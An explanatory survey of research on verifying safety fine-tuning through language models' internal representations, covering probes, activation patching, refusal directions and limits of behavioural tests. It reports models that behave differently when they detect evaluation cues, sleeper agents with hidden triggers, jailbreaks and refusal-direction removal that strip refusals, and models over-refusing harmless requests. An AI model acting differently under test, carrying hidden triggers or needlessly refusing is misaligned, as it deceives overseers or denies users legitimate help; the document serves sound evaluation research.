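# Checking safety fine-tuning by a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour

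## Why look inside a model to check its safety training?

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. Developers mostly check the result with behavioural tests, in which they send the model a set of prompts and judge its outputs. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. A smaller body of work checks the same training by examining the numbers that the model computes between prompt and answer. This requires white-box access, which covers the model's weights and internal computations as well as its outputs.

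### Layers, activations and training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its weights are billions of numbers learned in training. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a moderately sized model. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to a running sum called the "residual stream". The vector in that sum after a given layer is the activation at that layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines open models whose activations each hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers. The model computes new activations for each prompt, while its weights stay the same. A representation is the way a property of the text, such as the harmfulness of a request,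 appears in the activations.

Training comes in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model massive amounts of varied data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is the pretrained model, often called the base model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, this model reproduces whatever patterns were in its training text, including misinformation and toxicity, because it has only learned to predict text. It also doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) sent three pretrained models 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised, and the models gave harmful answers to between 33% and 72% of them.

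The second stage is post-training, and safety fine-tuning is part of it. Developers have three main methods.

- In supervised fine-tuning, the developer writes or collects good answers, which for a harmful request means a refusal, and trains the model to imitate them.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation, each training item is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, as *WildTrace* (2026) sets out, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
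- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. Where the scores come from human feedback, people first rank answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions then serve as the scores. Direct preference optimisation needs no such network, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains.

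Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the tests check only outputs, this process selects for the right outputs, however the model produces them internally.

### Following one request through a model

XSTest, a collection of 450 test prompts, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a person?" with "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A well-trained model refuses the first question and answers the second. Evaluators can trace what happens inside the model between the prompt and the response in three ways.

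A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. The checker runs a few hundred labelled prompts through the model, records each one's activation at a chosen layer, and fits a formula that separates harmful from harmless. The formula multiplies each number in a new prompt's activation x by a weight, adds up the products, and adds an offset, giving the score w · x + b. If the probe works, the question about a person scores high and the one about the program scores low. Probes are usually graded by AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An even simpler method uses the difference-in-means direction, the vector from the average activation of the harmless prompts to that of the harmful ones, and measures how far along it each new activation lies. Success with either method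 shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a linear formula can extract, but doesn't show whether the model uses it when it refuses.

To measure change, the checker runs the question about a person through the pretrained model and its safety-tuned version, then compares the two activations at the same layer. For a single prompt, the usual score is the cosine, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a set of prompts, many researchers use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the prompts are to one another inside each model and scores how well the two patterns of similarity agree, from 0 to 1. How far activations move depends heavily on the type of training. Tsatsos found cosines between 0.79 and 0.96 in models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, and 0.9998 or higher in a preliminary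 look at models trained only with reinforcement learning. These scores measure how much the activations changed, but they don't show whether the change concerns safety. As a control, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares the shift on harmful prompts with the shift on harmless ones. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the shift on harmful prompts was 2.27 times as large at the layer where the two shifts differed most.

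Activation patching goes further by changing the computation. The checker runs the question about a person and saves the activations at one layer. The checker then runs the question about the program, replaces its activations at that layer with the saved ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now refuses to explain how to stop a program, the copied activations were enough to cause the refusal. If it still answers, the refusal depends on something that wasn't copied. One pair of prompts is weak evidence, so researchers test many; Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs. Researchers can also copy activations from a safety-tuned model into the pretrained model it came from, using the same request for both. A related technique, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.

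Patching and steering are intervention tests, which change the model's weights or activations and measure the effect on its behaviour. Probes, similarity scores and behavioural tests are static checks, which observe the model without changing it.

### What a record of refusals leaves open

A model that refuses every harmful prompt in a test may still fail on prompts the test left out. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculated how many random prompts it takes to find a rare failure. If a share ε of test prompts triggers unsafe behaviour, a tester needs 1/ε prompts on average to find the first case, and at least ln(1/η)/ε prompts to find one with probability 1 − η. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the failure, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 30,000 prompts. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss it nine times out of ten. Users may encounter the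 failure far more often than testers do, which Srivastava compares to a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose buyer lives where it snows all winter.

These counts assume that prompts arrive at random, and a skilled tester who searches for weak points can often do better. Srivastava also constructs triggers scattered so that searching gives no advantage, but that is a worst case, and real weaknesses may well cluster where an attacker would look.

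A larger test improves coverage, but it helps less when different internal mechanisms produce the same outputs on every prompt tried. A model might refuse the question about killing a person because its internal representation of the request as harmful triggers a refusal, because the word "kill" appears, or because the prompt resembles a safety test, since some models respond to signs that they are being tested. The question about the Python process would expose a reaction to the word "kill", but only because someone thought to include it.

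Training on much the same data can lead to different internal mechanisms. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on plain example answers and another on examples that first reason about whether the request is safe. On a large set of disguised harmful prompts, the two versions gave harmful answers at almost the same rate, 35.3% and 36.6%. The researchers then measured the refusal direction, along which a model's tendency to refuse rises or falls, layer by layer. In the version trained on plain answers, its strength peaked in layers 22 to 30 and then declined, while in the version trained on reasoning it rose gradually through the whole network. However, the first version also refused 62.4% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 24.0% for the second, so a broader behavioural test would have told them apart without looking inside.

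### The verifiability argument

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses terms from statistics to ask whether a good enough behavioural test could always distinguish between candidate hypotheses about a model's alignment. An alignment hypothesis, written θ, fully describes how a model would behave in every possible interaction. A test can record only a limited set of interactions, and each hypothesis assigns a probability to every record the test could produce. A hypothesis is verifiable under that test only if no other hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to all of those records. If another does, no amount of data from the test can show which of the two is true.

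The paper's main theorem assumes that the test covers finitely many interactions and that the model can condition its behaviour on cues that correlate with being tested, such as a standard preamble. It also assumes that there are two hypotheses that agree on everything the test covers but disagree somewhere else. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can distinguish the two hypotheses, because the probability of a recorded conversation is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so hypotheses that agree on each part also agree on the whole.

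The result depends almost entirely on the last assumption, that the two hypotheses agree on everything tested. A test cannot separate hypotheses that do, so the important question is whether such rivals are realistic. Santos-Grueiro offers two illustrations. In a simulated grid with lava, one agent always avoids the lava, and another does so only when guardrails are plentiful, as they are in every test layout. Over 100,000 test runs each, the two failed at nearly identical rates, 0.009% and 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%.

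The second illustration is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that the author fine-tuned on about 1,500 examples to print one label when a preamble announced an evaluation and another when it announced normal use. On unseen prompts it printed the right label every time. This partly answers the objection that training would naturally avoid such rules, by showing that a model can learn one with little training. But the author trained the rule in on purpose, and the rule was brittle. When the preambles were reworded, the model printed the right label in only 15.9% of cases and no valid label in about two thirds. A tester who rephrased the preamble would have noticed something odd but would not have learned what the hidden rule was.

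The conclusion is only that a behavioural test cannot distinguish between the possible models that would pass it, some of which may behave badly elsewhere. The argument does not show that compliant models are deceptive or that testing is useless, and Santos-Grueiro rejects both readings. The paper also derives a mathematical bound showing that the less information a model receives about whether it is being tested, the less its overall behaviour can differ between testing and use. This suggests that behavioural tests could be improved by giving the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

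The argument also does not prove that looking inside a model will settle whether its safety training worked. Recording activations as well as outputs distinguishes two models if their internal computations differ on some prompt that the checker runs, but there is no guarantee that they will. The checker can record only finitely many activations and answers, so two models could match on all of them and still behave differently on the next prompt. A model's weights determine its behaviour on every prompt, so they contain the needed information in principle, but nobody can yet extract it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that, in practice, internal evidence of misalignment will convince people only if it rests at least partly on behaviour, for instance because what it reveals also predicts what the AI does. That seems right for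 probes, whose labels come from human judgements of prompts or from the model's own answers. Internal checks are best treated as an addition to behavioural evidence.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People may look inside a safety-tuned model to test quite different claims, and a measurement that supports one claim may provide no evidence about the others.

**The change claim** is that training altered how the model processes harmful requests. Comparing the model's activations before and after training addresses this claim directly, but the result depends on the method of comparison. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that such training left the raw geometry of activations largely unchanged, but that the same activations differed substantially when analysed with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite an activation as a short list of active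 features, many of them interpretable. A high similarity score between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that nothing important changed.

**The causal claim** is that the altered processing produces the refusals. Even an accurate probe cannot establish this; the evidence has to come from an intervention such as patching. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, a probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98 after fine-tuning in both model sizes tested, but the score of a second probe, for whether the model would refuse or comply, collapsed. An auditor who relied on the harmfulness probe alone would have seen nothing wrong.

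**The robustness claim** is that safe behaviour holds when someone disturbs the model by further training, steering or a disguised prompt. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ in robustness. The researchers made copies of one partly pretrained model with about 1 billion parameters and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, roughly 1% of the total. After the same supervised fine-tuning, all the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Identical preference training on general data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy whose pretraining ended with web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with safety text. The effect almost disappeared when the varied portion was a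 much smaller share of pretraining, so it may matter less in large commercial models. The refusal rates show that the copies differed in a way the earlier tests missed, but they don't show where in the model the difference lies.

Showing that a model's refusals depend on the processing added by safety training would not show that the model is robust, because that processing can still be easy to break. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that pass static checks, including a probe, but still comply with harmful requests after a small change to their activations.

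## What does safety fine-tuning change inside a model?

Safety fine-tuning may stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb by erasing the knowledge, or by adding something that keeps the model from using it. From late 2023, researchers tried to tell which by comparing models' internal representations before and after fine-tuning. Four studies published in 2023 and 2024, mostly on models that are small by current standards, found that the old capability largely survives. Research from 2025 and 2026 has mainly revised the account of what the training adds.

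### The wrapper experiments of 2023

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models simple enough that they knew what each one could do. They made some by using a software library, Tracr, to write a small program directly into a network's weights. They made others by training a small language model on strings of letters from a formal grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. They treated a capability as present if a linear formula could extract the correct answer from the activations at some layer, even if the model never output that answer.

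In the main experiment, researchers took a model that had learned to count the letter a and fine-tuned it to count the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, they gave every string exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by counting the a's as before and adding one.

When a model takes this shortcut, its accuracy at counting a's collapses, but the researchers could still recover the number of a's from its intermediate activations with a linear probe. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons (single units of the network) restored much of its ability to count a's and lowered its accuracy on b's. The researchers call the small added part a "wrapper", a thin transformation on top of a capability that remains intact.

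After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, they trained the models to count a's again and measured how quickly the old skill returned. Recovery took between 100 and 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of both letters, and about 3,000 when it had included hardly any b's. A control model that had learned to count b's but not a's needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights). The 3,000-step result is therefore much weaker evidence of a surviving skill than the 100-step one.

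The same team also ran experiments in ordinary English with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. The most effective of three fine-tuning methods cut twists to 12% of stories, according to an automatic classifier. A control model whose pretraining had contained no twists had the same rate, so a behavioural test would not have distinguished the two. But after 30 steps of training on twists, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%.

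None of these tasks involves a harmful request, and the result depends on training with a small learning rate. With the larger learning rate, the probe recovered less of the old count in some models, and some of the Tracr models changed which letters they attended to. Small adjustments tend to produce wrappers, but heavier training can change the underlying computation.

### Separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests

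*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same first author, applied this approach to refusal. The researchers built artificial prompts that combined a task with an object, as "design a bomb" combines "design" and "bomb". Neither half makes a request harmful by itself, since designing a bicycle is fine and so is recounting the history of bombs. They taught a small model to carry out the tasks, then trained it to print a single "null" token, representing a refusal, whenever the combination was unsafe. They compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and unlearning, which here meant training towards the preferred answer and away from the unwanted one.

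At each layer they calculated the average activation for safe prompts, μS, and for unsafe prompts, μU. They then scored each prompt's activation a by

τ = ‖a − μU‖ − ‖a − μS‖,

which is positive when the prompt lies closer to the safe average and negative when it lies closer to the unsafe one. After safety training the prompts fell into two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods pushed the clusters further apart. The researchers found a similar pattern in Meta's open models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B when they compared the pretrained models with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

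The Llama comparison isolates the effect of safety training less well than the artificial one. A chat model has been through all of post-training, including training to follow instructions, so safety training may not account for all of its differences from the pretrained version. The averages can also include activations from the answer itself, so some of the difference may arise because a refusal and a helpful reply are different text.

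To explain the clusters, the team subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it. They focused on the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The difference, ΔW, was small, but it responded strongly to activations from unsafe prompts and hardly at all to those from safe ones. Its output pointed in directions that the original weights could barely produce, which moved the unsafe prompts away from the safe ones.

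The researchers then scaled this change by a factor α, using weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly altered behaviour on unsafe prompts. Raising it above 1 made the model with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, and preserved its performance on safe prompts. Because the researchers changed the weights directly, the result supports the claim that the weight change causes the refusals, at least in the artificial setting.

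Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe prompts, and ΔW barely affected them. Some resemblance is unsurprising because the analysis covered only successful attacks. But the types of attack that succeeded most often also had the activations most similar to those of safe prompts. In a model with preference training, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2% across jailbreak types.

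### Preference training and toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an older 24-layer model that continues text and was not trained to refuse requests. The aim was to make its continuations less toxic. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then used it to find 128 vectors in the feed-forward blocks that make insults and obscenities more likely when active. As a check, they subtracted one of these vectors during generation, and the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

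Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, lowered the toxicity score further, to 0.208, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The weights barely changed: every group had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, and the toxic vectors were still there. Tiny changes across many layers together shifted the activations so that they bypassed the region where the toxic vectors switch on. When the researchers made seven of those vectors easier to trigger, toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, with no loss of fluency.

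Lee and colleagues' results support the main wrapper finding, but they found a change spread across many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues had traced their wrappers to a few components, often in the second half of the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty in preference training for drifting too far from the starting model may explain the difference, but they did not test this. Someone who checks a model by looking for one compact safety component could easily miss a distributed one.

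### The refusal direction

The best-known result of this period is that a single direction in a chat model's activations can control whether it refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed it by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Suppressing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

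Suppressing the direction hardly changed general ability. The largest Llama-3 model scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. But it lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, whose questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse. This is good evidence that refusal is separable from the knowledge a model withholds by refusing.

The refusal direction is named for its effect, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent something else, such as harm or danger. It also doesn't account for every refusal. With the direction suppressed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when they came alone, but with only 22.6% when its standard safety instructions came first, so something else in that model was still producing refusals.

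Later studies have found more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), which tests model safety in many languages, summarises two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The earlier finding that successful jailbreaks look like safe prompts may therefore hold for the processing that produces refusals but not for the whole model.

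*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones resembled one another most. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that all the kinds share a core set of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. A single direction therefore approximates how refusals can be controlled fairly well, but misses much of what the model represents about them.

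### From the pretrained model to the finished one

Studying only a finished model doesn't show when its refusal direction appeared. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) tracked the direction through OLMo 2 1B, an open model for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes versions from successive stages of training. At each stage, Labunets estimated the direction from 60 harmful prompts and measured how much refusals fell when it was removed.

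The pretrained model rarely refused, and suppressing the direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and the direction clearly influenced whether it refused. This influence was much larger after preference training and remained so in the later versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

The direction hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. It stayed closely aligned with the one in the finished model and similar in length, but its effect on behaviour grew. A checker who compared only the directions would have missed this growth and concluded that nothing important happened after the supervised stage.

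The comparison does not show that preference training caused this growth, because the stages also differ in their data and number of updates. Labunets also tested each direction on the prompts used to find it, so its effect on new prompts may be smaller. The pretrained model may also have another way of refusing that this method does not detect.

Other pretrained models do seem to have a refusal direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which pretrained models already refused some harmful instructions, and in which a tuned model's refusal direction also worked in the pretrained model. Its own experiments found that a pretrained model's refusal direction had only limited effect in the tuned version. If training had merely strengthened an existing refusal mechanism, that direction should have had more effect.

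Labunets also offers an explanation for why so much of refusal lies along one direction. Many training refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", so they all push the model's activations in a similar way. A quantity called stable rank measures this concentration, roughly by counting how many directions share the variation in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of the training refusals, it equals

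1 / max fₖ,

where fₖ is the share of refusals that begin with token k. If all refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If 16 openings are equally common, it is 16. The model's weights and existing predictions then distort this figure as the training signal passes back through the layers, so the activations don't simply inherit it.

In a controlled test, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry prompts and stopped training each copy once it refused about 60% of them. The training refusals had between 1 and 16 different opening tokens, depending on the copy. Copies trained on more varied openings had less concentrated refusal activations, and suppressing a single direction reduced their refusals less. So repetitive training data is partly responsible for the narrow mechanism, and developers may be able to make it less narrow. Labunets does not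 expect varied wording alone to be a complete defence.

### Same behaviour, different response to more training

In the matched-branches experiment by Lu and colleagues, copies of a model behaved alike after supervised fine-tuning but then lost different amounts of refusal under preference training. This suggests that the model's existing internal state matters as well as what training adds.

Two of the six copies ended their pretraining on web text, and the others on mathematics, synthetic educational text, discussion of norms and AI behaviour, or safety text. The safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them, was the only kind that protected refusals consistently across the tests. The text about norms contained more explicit refusal language but did not protect refusals consistently, which is evidence against the idea that the model had merely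 memorised refusal phrases.

The order of the training text also mattered. The researchers trained two further copies on the same web text and safety text, but in opposite orders. Preference training lowered the refusal rate on the harmful prompts in XSTest by 34.8 percentage points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when it came first.

The difference also appeared when the later training had nothing to do with safety. The team used reinforcement learning to teach two copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy whose pretraining ended with web text, but by only 6.1 points in the one that ended with safety text. However, the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests after preference training, and the two copies' outputs differed at most weakly in harmfulness when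 scored by a separate classifier.

Lu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models but did not find it. In a single pair of copies, preference training changed the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and their activations drifted by similar amounts. A probe based on the refusal direction did not cleanly separate the copies either.

### Thin wrapper or deeper change?

The thin-wrapper view combines several claims, some better supported than others. The best-supported claim is that harmful capabilities survive safety fine-tuning. The evidence comes from several methods, including retraining in the counting experiments and suppressing the refusal direction in large chat models. The claim that fine-tuning can change behaviour with very small changes to the weights is also well supported. However, Lee and colleagues show that the small size of a weight change indicates little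 about its effects. They found that toxicity fell by more than half even though every group of weights stayed almost the same.

The evidence is weaker that the added part is compact and always much the same. The offset in GPT-2 ran through many layers, and the refusal direction gained influence between training stages. The layer-by-layer comparison of the two Qwen3-8B versions and the sparse-autoencoder analysis of supervised fine-tuning also count against this claim. On balance, safety fine-tuning seems to leave most of the knowledge in place but substantially change how its use is controlled. Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and even results from the 72-billion-parameter model in the 2024 study can't be assumed to hold for the largest commercial systems.

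Most safety-tuned models retain knowledge of explosives, including those that refuse reliably. A certification scheme that failed any model in which a probe detected this knowledge would therefore fail nearly every model and would not distinguish good safety training from bad.

A capability's presence does matter when a developer claims to have removed it. A checker could test that claim with a method based on the TinyStories experiment, retraining the model on the supposedly missing skill and comparing its progress with that of a control model that never had it. If the developer's model learns much faster than the control, the capability was probably still there. A suitable control is easy to train for plot twists but expensive to train for a large commercial model.

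If the wrapper view is right, a checker should test whether the added control responds to disguised requests as well as plain ones, and how much disturbance it can withstand. The result would apply only to the exact weights tested. Jain and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper that a customer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task.

If the change goes deeper, measuring one direction or a few late layers could miss it. The checker therefore also needs evidence from outside the finished model, such as versions from before and after each training stage and a record of the training data. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report the last data used in pretraining alongside a model's scores.

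## What can a linear probe show about safety training?

A checker can test whether a linear probe can extract information about harmfulness from the representations of both a pretrained model and its safety-tuned version. But a high probe score may reflect the wording of the prompts or something the model learned in pretraining, and a model can recognise harm without refusing.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

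The first step is to choose prompts, and the harmless ones matter as much as the harmful ones. If the harmful prompts are about poison and the harmless ones are about holidays, a probe can separate them by the word "poison" alone, so its success doesn't show how the model represents harm. XSTest reduces this problem by using the same alarming words in both groups.

Next, the researcher chooses which layer and token position to probe. A model computes an activation for every token at every layer, which means hundreds for even a short prompt. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight tokens, tried every layer, and kept the layer that worked best on the training prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on which prompts were in the training set. Choosing the layer by its performance on the test prompts would inflate the result, because the best of several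 dozen layers looks good partly by luck.

The checker then fits a logistic regression, which turns the probe's score, s = w · x + b, into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Fitting adjusts the weights w and the offset b until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A score of zero means p = 0.5, the default threshold for flagging a prompt. Tsatsos also used the standard penalty on large weights, which matters when a probe has thousands of weights and is fitted to only 450 prompts.

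Finally, the checker tests the probe on kinds of prompt left out of its training data. XSTest has 18 types, including homonyms (such as "killing" a process), figurative language and historical events. Tsatsos merged them into eight groups, each with harmless prompts and their harmful counterparts, then trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each group. This is a harder test than holding out random prompts because, when homonyms are held out, for example, the training set contains no homonym questions. However, any two of the eight runs share six training groups, so the results aren't independent and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

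### A new probe or a frozen one

To compare two versions of a model, the checker can fit a new probe to each, which tests whether each contains the information in linear form. A stricter test is to fit one probe to the pretrained model, freeze its weights and offset, and apply it to the successor. To pass this test, the information must also be in much the same place in the successor.

The distinction matters because two models can hold the same information in different coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, considered two models that give identical output scores on every input. Under standard technical conditions, they proved that the models' final-layer activations differ only by a reversible linear transformation A and a shift t, so that x′ = Ax + t. Any linear probe on the first model then has an exact equivalent on the second:

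w · A⁻¹(x′ − t) + b.

This is again a weighted sum plus an offset, so whether a linear probe can read a property doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. It may depend on that choice if the probe is restricted to a few individual numbers in the activation. Lee and Kondor also proved that, among probe families built from a fixed number of adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to a given degree are stable in this way. Linear probes, which have degree 1, are the simplest useful case.

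The result supports using linear probes over more arbitrary designs, but it doesn't show that a successful probe detects harm, since a linear probe can detect particular words just as easily. The proof also covers only the final layer, and most safety probes use earlier ones. The result doesn't justify using a frozen probe on the second model either, because the equivalent probe there has different weights.

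Whether a frozen probe works therefore has to be tested. Tsatsos took four pretrained models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1. The table gives AUCs on XSTest and the angle between the pretrained model's difference-in-means direction and the successor's.

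| Pretrained model (AUC of its own probe) | Successor | Frozen probe | New probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
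| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the frozen probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for training, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053. The frozen probe held up partly because prompts were slightly easier to separate in the successors than in the pretrained models. A new probe did better than the frozen one in all eight XSTest comparisons, so reusing the frozen probe did lose some performance.

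The frozen probe worked about as well on the distilled models, whose training was meant to teach reasoning, as on the chat models. So a frozen probe that still works on a successor shows that harmfulness remains readable in much the same place, but not that the successor has had any safety training.

### Why a rotation of 35 degrees does so little damage

Suppose the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds of equal spread σ, with their centres a distance D apart. A probe pointing straight from one centre to the other finds a separation of D/σ. If the successor's clouds have turned by an angle θ relative to the frozen probe, the distance between the centres along the probe's direction shrinks to D cos θ. The spread stays the same because the clouds are round, so the probe keeps

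(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

of the separation. At 30° that is 87%, and at 35.1°, the largest rotation in the table, it is 82%.

AUC falls much less than the separation. For clouds of this kind, AUC = Φ(d / √2), where d is the separation in units of the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, the new probe's AUC of 0.930 corresponds to a separation of about 2.09. Keeping 82% of that separation leaves 1.71, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.886. The frozen probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

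On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, 6 to 16 percentage points more than the angles predicted. This may be because some of the rotation went into directions that the probe does not measure. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory, and the chat models did not show it consistently. Their results ranged from 8 points above the prediction to 7 points below.

A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along w. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so training could change them in the 4,095 dimensions orthogonal to w without affecting the score. Lee and Kondor call such directions "probe-invisible". The score can therefore stay steady even if training greatly changes how the model handles harmful requests.

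The rotation alone, however, is not a sign that training reworked the representation of harm. Tsatsos compared the safety direction with 38 control directions, built the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Under distillation, the control directions rotated by similar amounts, and the one for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family.

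Earlier work on "sleeper agents" suggests that frozen probes stop working when moved to a different pretrained model. Researchers deliberately train sleeper agents to behave normally until a trigger appears, and harmfully afterwards. According to Tsatsos's summary, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that a direction taken from a pair of contrasting prompts could detect the trigger. The same direction worked across sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they came from the same pretrained model, but not across different pretrained models.

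### Harmful requests or alarming words?

A probe should do better than a classifier that receives only the text of the prompt. Tsatsos trained several such classifiers on XSTest. One that counted single words reached an AUC of 0.679, and the best, which counted strings of three to five characters, reached 0.728. The probes on the pretrained models scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the best text classifier in every test group, so on XSTest they detected more than surface wording.

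The probes did less well on the second prompt set, which came mostly from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. It contained 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation had judged safe. The probes separated the two groups with AUCs between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B the advantage was only 0.03. When Tsatsos replaced the safe prompts with 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, every probe's AUC was at least 0.944. A probe's AUC can therefore rise from mediocre to nearly perfect just because the harmless prompts are easier to tell from the toxic ones.

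At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 38% to 68% of them on the distilled models. Some of these false alarms may be due to errors in OR-Bench's labels, which come from moderation rather than an independent judgement of harm, but there are probably too many for mislabelling to explain them all.

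Choosing a different threshold did not solve the problem. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Any pass mark based on a raw probe score, or on the distance between two clusters of activations, may have the same problem.

Another 2026 study, by Wang and colleagues, was more critical of probes. According to Tsatsos, it found that probes for malicious requests had learned trigger words and the phrasing of instructions, that simple word counts did just as well, and that both the probes and the word counts failed on new kinds of data. Tsatsos's results on OR-Bench partly support these findings, but those on XSTest show that they don't apply to every probe.

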